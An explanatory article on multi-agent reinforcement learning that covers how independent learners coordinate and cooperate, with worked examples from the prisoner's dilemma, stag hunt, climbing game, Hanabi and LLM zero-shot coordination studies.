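# How learning agents come to cooperate without a central coordinator

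## Several learners in one world: the basic ideas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each program's reward depends on what the others do. Examples in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) include warehouse robots that share aisles, cars that meet at junctions and software that trades in electronic markets. The field takes its learning methods from reinforcement learning, which began with a single learner. It takes a vocabulary from game theory for describing situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices.

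### A single learner

An agent is a program that observes, acts and receives rewards or instructions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed; the rule may select one action or assign probabilities to several. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to try actions and shift its policy towards those that bring higher rewards.

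What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts for 7.29 today. γ can also represent the probability that the interaction continues after each step. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, and patience matters a good deal when agents meet repeatedly.

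Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, shows the mechanics. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each a guess at the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between what the agent just experienced and what its table predicted, and α sets how much of that gap each update corrects. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the correct values under certain conditions, a result that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) summarise in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*. The proof assumes that the environment's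 rules stay the same while the agent learns.

### Several learners: the stochastic game

The usual model for more than one agent is the stochastic game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. It consists of

- a set of agents, 1 to n, and a set of states;
- for each agent i, a set of actions and a reward function Rᵢ;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
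- a probability distribution over starting states.

At each step, all agents see the state and choose their actions at the same time. The state then changes according to T, and each agent receives its own reward. In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent receives an observation instead of the state. The observation may be incomplete or wrong, so the agent's policy usually has to draw on its past observations too. A stochastic game with one agent is the ordinary single-learner problem, and one with a single state is a repeated game with a single payoff table.

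Game theorists commonly assume that the players know the rules. Learning agents typically don't know the transition function or the other agents' rewards. Often they don't know their own reward function either, and only see each reward as they receive it.

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the main division between settings with a running example in which robots move about a grid and collect items. Each robot and each item has a level, and a group of robots standing next to an item can lift it only if their levels add up to at least the item's. If every robot receives +1 whenever anyone lifts anything, the setting is common-interest, because all agents receive the same reward and their only problem is to choose compatible actions. If only the robots that did the lifting receive a reward, the setting is mixed-motive, because the robots compete for the light items but need each other to lift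 the heavy ones. In a zero-sum setting, such as chess, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents one's gain is the other's loss and they have no reason to cooperate.

### Two payoff tables and the Nash equilibrium

Much of the theory can be explained with two small games. In both tables, agent 1 picks the row, agent 2 picks the column, and agent 1's payoff comes first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

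| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Strictly speaking, it is a mixed-motive game, because the hunters' payoffs differ when only one goes for the stag. But both hunters rank joint cooperation first, unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma.

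A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Write π for the policies of all agents, π₋ᵢ for those of everyone except i, and Uᵢ for agent i's expected return. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π).

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, although each agent would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents that each learn for their own reward often end up in mutual defection in practice.

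The stag hunt has three equilibria. In one, both hunters choose stag; in another, both choose hare; and in the third, both randomise. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, choosing stag yields 4p on average and choosing hare yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. These are equal at p = 2/3, so when both hunters choose stag with that probability, neither can gain by changing, and each gets an average payoff of about 2.67. An equilibrium therefore need not be unique or good, since it requires only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

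Repeating a game adds many more equilibria. The folk theorems cover games that patient agents repeat indefinitely. Roughly, they show that any combination of average payoffs the agents can produce is an equilibrium, provided each agent gets at least what the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection both meet it, as do many unequal arrangements in between, and the theorems don't determine which one the agents will reach.

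### Why learning together is harder

The simplest way to learn in company is to ignore it. An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. What it faces is then a blend of the true rules and the others' habits:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × ∏ πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do and the product over those agents j. The function T never changes. The policies πⱼ do, because the others are learning too, and so the environment shifts under the learner. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

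In the stag hunt, hunting stag is worth 2 when the other hunter does so half the time and 3.6 when the other does so nine times in ten, although the game itself hasn't changed. An agent's expected return can therefore rise or fall while its own policy stays the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out formally. When this happens, the convergence proof for a single Q-learner no longer applies.

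According to the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this disturbance comes from the structured learning of the other agents, not from random noise. That structure means the disturbance doesn't average out and is harder to ignore, but also that an agent could in principle anticipate or steer it.

Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: A Selective Overview of Theories and Algorithms*, conclude that independent learners can fail to converge outside a few special settings but often perform acceptably. Failing to converge is not always bad for the agents. Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised independent Q-learner in 2010, and Albrecht and colleagues report that in games like the prisoner's dilemma it can behave chaotically while its average reward is higher than it would be at equilibrium.

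The other difficulty is the choice among equilibria. Two hunters who start out acting at random each face p = 1/2, where stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare 2.5, so both shift towards hare. Each shift lowers p for the other hunter, which makes stag even worse, and the pair can settle on payoffs of 2, 2 even though 4, 4 is available. This can happen without any conflict of interest, because hare is the safer choice while the other hunter's behaviour is uncertain, as it always is early in learning.

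Language-model agents add a complication because they can change in two ways. Training alters their weights, the numbers inside the network, and the text of the current conversation, their context, alters their behaviour while the weights stay fixed. Change through context can take only a few exchanges, whereas training takes many episodes, but it is lost when the conversation ends unless something stores it. Weis and colleagues demonstrated change through context in small sequence models, which are related to language models but far simpler than deployed chatbots. They trained an agent on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without telling it which strategy it faced. Within a single episode of 100 rounds, the trained agent identified its opponent's strategy and switched to the best reply.

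### What "without a central coordinator" means

A central coordinator is a single party that assigns actions, roles or rewards to all the agents while they act or learn. Researchers use "decentralised" loosely, so it helps to separate three things a central party can do.

A central controller can direct action by reading every agent's observations and choosing the joint action, which turns the problem back into a single-learner one. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. Albrecht and colleagues compared a central Q-learner with two independent ones on an 11-by-11 grid with one item that either robot could lift and one that needed both. Over 50 training runs, the independent pair learned faster because each robot had 6 actions to explore in each state, while the central learner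 had 36. Both arrangements reached the same optimal plan of 13 steps. Central control gave no advantage here, but the task was small and both robots could see all of it, so the result is not a general case against central control.

During training, a central trainer can supply information or gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to adjust a policy to increase the return. The trainer has access to the full state and every agent's actions, and after training each agent acts on its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative learning.

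A central coordinator can also set the rewards. Even if it plays no part in choosing actions or computing gradients, it can give every agent the same team score or change the payoffs until cooperation is worthwhile.

In the strict sense, agents learn without a central coordinator when nobody does any of this once learning has begun, and the payoffs come from the world itself, as a seller's profit comes from its sales. Many methods called "decentralised" don't meet this definition. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) acknowledges that the decentralised methods he covers give all agents one joint reward. These methods also have every agent run the same algorithm and update at the same time, and those with convergence guarantees lose them if the agents don't. Independent PPO, a popular method of this kind, achieved its impressive results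 with versions in which the agents share one network, so they are "not technically decentralized". Some methods described as "fully" decentralised assume that the agents communicate throughout.

When agents share a reward but choose their actions independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent. The gradient of the team's expected return with respect to agent i's parameters therefore involves only agent i's own policy and the shared return. An agent that follows its own gradient takes its part of the step that a central trainer would have taken for the whole team. Peshkin and colleagues proved this in 2000, and Amato cites it to explain why decentralised and centrally trained methods often perform alike. The argument fails when agents have separate rewards, because they are no longer all increasing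 the same quantity. Since a shared reward already aligns the agents' updates, cooperation under one is weaker evidence about uncoordinated learning than cooperation among agents with separate rewards.

### Three senses of "aligning goals"

Aligning the goals of several agents can mean different things. Du and colleagues divide cooperative learning into work on teams with a common reward and work on agents with individual rewards, and the second group needs to be divided further.

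Agents in a team already share a goal, but they still have to coordinate their actions. For example, in a game where two agents each get a reward of 10 if they press the same button and 0 if they don't, both gain by matching, but they can still press different buttons.

In other work, researchers change the agents' goals. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

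Another approach is to keep the agents' goals as they are and look for behaviour that benefits both. Drivers who care only about their own journey times still have reason to avoid hitting each other, and two self-interested agents in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation because each one's future payoffs depend on how it treats the other now. This cooperation depends on the circumstances. If both agents know which round is the last, a self-interested agent has a reason to defect in it, while an agent rewarded with the sum of both payoffs does not.

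## Coordination: acting compatibly when everyone wants the same thing

In game theory, coordination is equilibrium selection under a shared reward. Several sets of policies are Nash equilibria, and agents that choose separately have to end up in the same one, preferably the best. Cooperation in the narrower sense arises when agents' interests conflict, and it requires an agent to pass up a gain.

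When all agents share the same reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. If one agent could gain by deviating from it, everyone's return would rise, which is impossible because the return is already the highest available. Two cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma can each gain by defecting, but a team with a shared reward has no reason to leave its best outcome, so its difficulty is reaching that outcome in the first place.

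The easiest case is the button-matching game, with its payoffs of 10 and 0. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran two independent Q-learners on this game 100 times. The agents soon settled on a matching pair, and each of the two possible pairs came up in about half the trials. Agents that could see each other's choices and estimated a value for every pair of actions did only slightly better.

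### The climbing game

The same paper introduced a harder test, the climbing game. Agent A picks the row, agent B picks the column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best pair is (a0, b0), which pays 11. But learners explore almost at random to begin with, so each one faces a partner that picks its three actions about equally often. Against such a partner the average payoffs are:

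| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| **Agent B** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |

A's action a0, for example, averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33. Both agents therefore start with action 2, the safe choice, and get 5. While A keeps playing a2, B discovers that b1 yields 6 and switches. A then switches to a1, which yields 7 against b1, while a2 yields only 6. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in their learners, which then stayed at (a1, b1).

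That pair is an equilibrium, and the agents can't move from it to the payoff of 11 gradually. If A alone tries a0, both lose 30. B would have to play b0 in more than about 47% of rounds, and b1 in the rest, for a0 to give A a higher average reward than a1. As exploration falls over time, B becomes less likely to play b0 that often. Claus and Boutilier argued that in repeated common-interest games like this one, Q-learners whose exploration fades in a suitable way will almost surely reach some equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

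Researchers call the underlying error relative overgeneralisation, in which a learner undervalues an action because its average includes all the times its partner failed to match that action. The problem gets worse as the team grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version for n agents in which a risky action pays n if everybody chooses it and nothing if only some do, while two safe actions pay n/2 if nobody chooses the risky one. When six agents act at random, the risky action pays 0.02 on average and a safe one 0.40, although full coordination on the risky action would pay 6.

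Modern algorithms make the same mistake. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine of them on 25 rounds of the climbing game, where perfect play earns 275 and playing (a1, b1) every round earns 175. The algorithms averaged between 170 and 195. The paper also tested them on a game in which two pairs of actions earn 10, a safe pair earns 2, and mixing actions from the two good pairs incurs a penalty. With no penalty, all nine earned about 250, the maximum. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine earned about 50, the total from playing the safe pair every round.

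One remedy is optimism, valuing each action by the best payoff it could bring if the partner matched it. In the climbing game, this values a0 at 11, a1 at 7 and a2 at 6. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic update reached the full 275, while the methods it was compared with got 150 to 175. Optimism works less well when several pairs of actions are equally good. In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier's purely optimistic agents did badly because they couldn't tell which good pair the partner would aim for. Agents that also weighed how likely the partner was to match them reached a best pair every time.

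### Which agent earned the reward?

A shared reward also creates a credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues point out that a single team score doesn't show which agent did something useful and which teammate was unhelpful at the same moment.

Some agents learn to do nothing as a result. Suppose one warehouse robot fetches 10 items an hour, but when a second robot, still learning, tries to help, it gets in the way and the team fetches only 8. Standing still earns a higher score, so the second robot may never practise enough to find out that two skilled robots could fetch 15. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and trace it to partial observability, which means that agents receive rewards for events they couldn't see. The inactive robot gains nothing from its inactivity, unlike an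 agent that deliberately leaves the work to others.

Sunehag and colleagues proposed value-decomposition networks, or VDN, which learn to split the team's value into one part per agent:

1. Each agent's network reads only that agent's own history τᵢ and estimates a value Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ) for each of its actions.
2. The trainer adds up the values of the chosen actions: Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.
3. It compares Q_tot with the team reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, as in ordinary Q-learning.
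4. It passes the error back through the sum and adjusts every agent's network.

Training includes no measure of what each agent contributed, but the sum can fit the team's results across many situations only if each Qᵢ follows the part of those results that varies with agent i's behaviour. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. Because Q_tot is a sum, these separate choices also maximise it.

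A sum is too simple for many tasks. If VDN fits the climbing game with all nine action pairs weighted equally, the closest sum is 8.78 for (a2, b2) and −9.22 for the best pair, (a0, b0).

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a mixing network, whose weights can depend on the full state. It keeps one restriction, the monotonicity condition:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

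Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's value, so each agent can still choose its best action separately and together they maximise Q_tot. The mixing network can, for example, give one robot's work more weight when the other is far away.

The condition also limits which payoffs the mixture can represent, because each agent's ranking of its actions must stay the same whatever the others do. In the climbing game, a0 is A's best action against b0 and its worst against b1, so no monotonic mixture can represent its payoffs. VDN and QMIX both averaged 175 on this game in the tests by Papoudakis and colleagues. Later methods such as QTRAN and QPLEX loosen the restriction.

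Another weakness is that Q-learning tends to overestimate values, because taking the maximum of many noisy estimates favours those that happen to be too high. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simple assumptions about the noise, the upper bound on this overestimation grows with the square root of the number of agents. To reduce it, the method averages the estimates for joint actions close to the apparent best one, giving more weight to those with similar effects.

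Counterfactual baselines handle credit differently. The method COMA, published by Foerster and colleagues in 2018, trains a central critic, a network that estimates the team's return from everyone's actions. It then compares what agent i did with what it would have done on average, holding the others' actions fixed:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | τᵢ) Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′. If B plays b1 in the climbing game and A chooses at random, A's baseline is (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67. Choosing a1 then earns A a credit of 7 + 5.67 = 12.67, and choosing a0 earns it −24.33. The credit is correct given what B did, but it pushes A away from the action that the best pair needs. Solving credit assignment therefore doesn't solve equilibrium selection. COMA also proved unstable in practice. It was among the weakest methods in most of the tasks that Papoudakis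 and colleagues tried, because its estimates of the advantage varied so much.

### What central training buys

VDN, QMIX and COMA all rely on a central trainer. After training, each agent keeps only its own policy or value network and acts without the mixing network or critic.

Papoudakis and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps. In a simulated warehouse where each robot sees only the 3-by-3 area around itself, they compared independent PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, with a version whose critic received joint information. In the smallest warehouse with four robots, the central critic raised the return from 31.8 to 49.4. With two robots, which rarely blocked each other, it raised the return only from 20.2 to 21.2. Central information therefore helped most where robots had to avoid teammates they couldn't see. VDN and QMIX scored below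 1 in all the warehouse tasks, apparently because rewards were too rare for them to learn how to divide the value.

The choice of learning method can matter more than central information. In one of the larger foraging tasks, where a perfect score is 1, independent Q-learning scored 0.22. An independent actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, scored 0.93, and the same method with a central critic scored 0.95. Non-stationarity affected the actor-critic method less because it trained only on fresh experience, while the Q-learner trained on stored experience from when its teammates behaved differently. The agents shared one network in all these runs, which gave even the "independent" learners some help.

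Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined how that non-stationarity depends on crowding. Agents on a square grid had to reach a single goal. Yamaguchi varied the grid's width from 8 to 32 cells and the density of agents from about 3% to 50% of cells, training 50 runs in each of 19 conditions. He measured how often every agent reached the goal and how much the Q-learning error fluctuated, an indirect sign that the other agents' learning was changing the environment.

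Agents coordinated stably on small, sparse grids, but on large or crowded grids they almost never all arrived. Between these extremes, coordination formed and broke down repeatedly, for example with 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid. When Yamaguchi removed the label that told each agent which one it was, the fluctuations and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the instability.

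The experiment is less decentralised than its description as "fully independent" suggests, because all agents shared one network and one store of experience. Each agent was also rewarded only for its own arrival, so it gained nothing when the others arrived. The boundaries between regimes depend partly on thresholds that Yamaguchi set from the same data. Crowding clearly made learning harder, but the evidence for something like a physical phase transition is weaker.

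### Partners who never trained together

All the results so far come from self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with. This allows a team to succeed using a private code. Such codes are especially useful in Hanabi, a card game for two to five players. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and have to play cards in the right order using a limited supply of hints. A perfect score is 25. One team may learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", and another that it means "throw it away". Each code works for the team that learned it, but a team that mixes players from both fails because they read the same hint differently.

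Researchers measure this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. If J(π¹, π′²) is the return when player 1 comes from one run and player 2 from another, the cross-play score of two pairs averages both ways of mixing them:

XP(π, π′) = ½ [ J(π¹, π′²) + J(π′¹, π²) ].

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they play well together the first time they meet. Their developers may agree on a general learning method beforehand, but not on a strategy for a particular game.

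Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in 2020 to remove choices that depend on arbitrary labels. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, explain it with this game, in which both players again receive the number in the cell:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

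Self-play leads to both players choosing 1 or both choosing 2, for a payoff of 2. But swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the game unchanged, so separately trained teams will settle on each about equally often, and players from different teams will average 0 when paired. Other-play applies such a swap to each player at random during training. A pair that always chooses 1 then gets 2 half the time and −2 the other half, while a pair that always chooses 3 gets 1 regardless of the labels, so other-play selects 3.

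Other-play requires the designer to know a game's symmetries in advance, which is hard in a complicated world. Some games also have several incompatible solutions that score equally well under other-play. Another worry was that results might depend on developers using identical code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by comparing 11 implementations of other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players peek at hidden cards and group them by colour. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones, but all 11 were variants of one base algorithm.

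Forkel and colleagues found a simpler method that needs no list of symmetries. They gave independent PPO a larger bonus for acting randomly during training, then had each agent always take its most probable action. Hanabi scores changed dramatically:

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
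| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

The three-action game shows why this works. Against a random partner, actions 1 and 2 average 0.33 and action 3 averages 1, so randomness in training favours the action that works best with strangers. The same averaging misleads learners in the climbing game, where a large enough bonus would leave them at (a2, b2) with a payoff of 5. Forkel and colleagues also found failures. In Yokai, cross-play matched self-play only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

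Another approach is to train with varied partners, so that no single code works well with all of them. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a pool of others at different skill levels. Jha and colleagues reported in 2025 that varying the environment can also prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, because a code tied to one layout is of little use in the next.

### Where cross-play stands in 2026

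Language models start with shared knowledge, but it doesn't always help them coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light at no loss, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code, removing the wall is best because it guarantees 5.

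Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted "on" as dog, and each model's written reasoning described its choice as the usual or natural one. Agents that wrote programs often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. An instruction to avoid arbitrary codes reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious in games where they had time to establish a code as they played.

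Newer models do much better when they can test their ideas. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models two hours to write a program that plays a game and to improve it by running it against itself. The instructions asked for a program that would work with unknown partners. One test was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes, often with different information about the order. Averaged over its six standard kitchens, the scores were:

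| Method | With its own partner | With a separately produced partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, writing code | 185 | 176 |

When paired with strangers, agents trained by fictitious co-play outscored those trained by self-play in four of the six kitchens, but their scores were still low. The programs written by different models also worked well together. Models may coordinate partly because they learned from similar texts, much as people rely on a common understanding of what actions mean. Memory of these kitchens is unlikely to be the main reason, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them and the models also did well in two newly designed ones.

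Hanabi shows how far agreement among similar agents can be from agreement with people. Chirra and colleagues paired two-player agents with bots trained on human games, and with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players:

| Method | Self-play | Separate run | Human-trained bots | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, large random bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
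| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had moved at random, which prevents hidden codes from building up. The random bonus made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did slightly worse with the human-trained bots than ordinary independent PPO agents did. They had all learned the same way of playing, which differed from the way humans play.

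The hybrid scored best with both kinds of bot. Its neural network learned by self-play, with an added reward for agreeing with a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from a description of the human conventions. Someone therefore had to put into words the conventions that human players had developed through play.

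## Social dilemmas: why independent learners defect

In a social dilemma the agents have separate rewards, and each gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate.

Game theorists name the four payoffs of a two-player game R, for mutual cooperation; P, for mutual defection; T, for defecting against a cooperator; and S, for cooperating with a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when

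- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited;
- T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players have both greed and fear as reasons to defect. In the stag hunt they have only fear, since a hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who goes for the stag. The stag hunt therefore meets this definition, although it fails the stricter one in which defecting always gives the higher payoff. In the game of chicken, players have only greed as a reason to defect. Defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

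### Why the gradient points to defection

Take an agent without memory that cooperates with probability p, and a partner that cooperates with probability q. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the agent's expected payoff is

U = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p(1 + q).

Its gradient in the agent's own cooperation rate is

∂U/∂p = −(1 + q).

The gradient is negative for every q, so an agent that follows it always moves towards defection. It equals −[(1 − q)(P − S) + q(T − R)], the negative of a weighted average of fear (P − S) and greed (T − R). Here fear is 1 and greed is 2, so the slope gets steeper as the partner becomes more cooperative.

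Two such agents that both start by cooperating half the time earn 2.25 each on average. If one of them lowers its cooperation rate to 0.4, it gains 0.15 and its partner loses 0.35. The partner has the same incentive. Each reduction raises the payoff of the agent that makes it, given the other's rate at the time, so both continue until they always defect and earn 1 each.

Q-learners can depart from this path because they act on estimates of each action's value. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. Two identical Q-learners that start with optimistic estimates can stay near the point where they value both actions equally, and cooperate most of the time. This requires an exploration rate below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.29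 when b is twice c. Defecting would still give a higher payoff, but the agents try it too rarely to learn this.

### Does repetition rescue cooperation?

A tempting argument runs as follows: agents usually meet more than once, repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium, and so learning agents will find it.

Repetition can indeed make cooperation an equilibrium if the agents are patient. The standard example is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Against it, permanent cooperation returns R/(1 − γ), while defecting now returns T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

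γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. With γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting 5.4.

The agents also need memory. A memoryless agent can't respond to what its partner did, so its gradient is the same in every round. If each agent remembers one round, it can choose a separate action after each of the four possible outcomes, which gives 16 strategies per agent and 256 pairs. Citing earlier work, Meylahn and Schäfer report in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) that only three of these strategies can form an equilibrium when both agents use them: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents chose the same action in the last round and defects if they didn't.

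Always defecting is an equilibrium no matter how patient the agents are, and it is easier to reach than grim trigger. Under grim trigger, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner already cooperates and punishes defection. Early in learning, the partner acts almost at random, and defecting earns a higher reward against a partner whose choices don't depend on the past. As in the climbing game, learners may never reach a good equilibrium even when one exists.

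Exploration also disrupts cooperation. If each agent departs from its strategy by accident in 5% of rounds, two agents playing the one-round version of grim trigger cooperate for about ten rounds before an accident interrupts them. They resume only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average, so they cooperate with each other in 2.5% of rounds overall. Two win-stay lose-shift agents usually return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, and they cooperate with each other in about 82% of rounds.

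But win-stay lose-shift forgives so quickly that it punishes defection only lightly. An agent that defects against it gets T and then P before cooperation resumes, while an agent that kept cooperating would get R both times. Cooperating is better only if R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P). With the payoffs in our table, that threshold is exactly 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Win-stay lose-shift, which can recover from accidents, is therefore not an equilibrium in this prisoner's dilemma, and the cooperative equilibrium that is available does not survive them.

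### When learners do settle on cooperation

Other payoffs are more favorable to cooperation. Geng and colleagues derived conditions under which cooperation is stable for reinforcement learners, meaning that small disturbances to the agents' value estimates die out. The thresholds in the last column follow from the payoffs in their simulations, where the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost.

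| What sustains cooperation | Condition | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | 0.20 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
| Reputations, which agents can see with probability v | γv > c/b | 0.22 (v = 0.9) |
| A shared environment that any defection degrades | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 0.33 |

In the last row, b_A = 5 is the benefit of cooperating while the environment is healthy, and b_B = 2 is the benefit once it has degraded. Mutual cooperation restores the environment. Agents can then cooperate without knowing each other's past, because the consequences of defection persist in the state of the environment. All four conditions favour agents that value the future. The table omits tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, because the best reply to it is either to always cooperate or to always defect.

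Geng and colleagues also ran simulations in which the agents' initial estimates favoured defection in every situation. Over 100 runs with one-round memory, the agents moved from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift. This is evidence that independent learners can learn to cooperate even when they start by defecting, though the high benefit and a γ of 0.999 favoured cooperation. Mutual defection was also stable, but the agents escaped it through random errors caused by learning from limited samples. Larger batches of experience per update reduce these errors and can leave agents stuck in defection for longer.

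In these simulations, exploration faded to 1%. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that deployed agents will probably keep exploring because their surroundings keep changing. Critics have also suspected that some of the cooperation in earlier studies arose only because exploration died out. With constant exploration, agents keep moving between strategies indefinitely, so it is more useful to measure how much of the time they cooperate.

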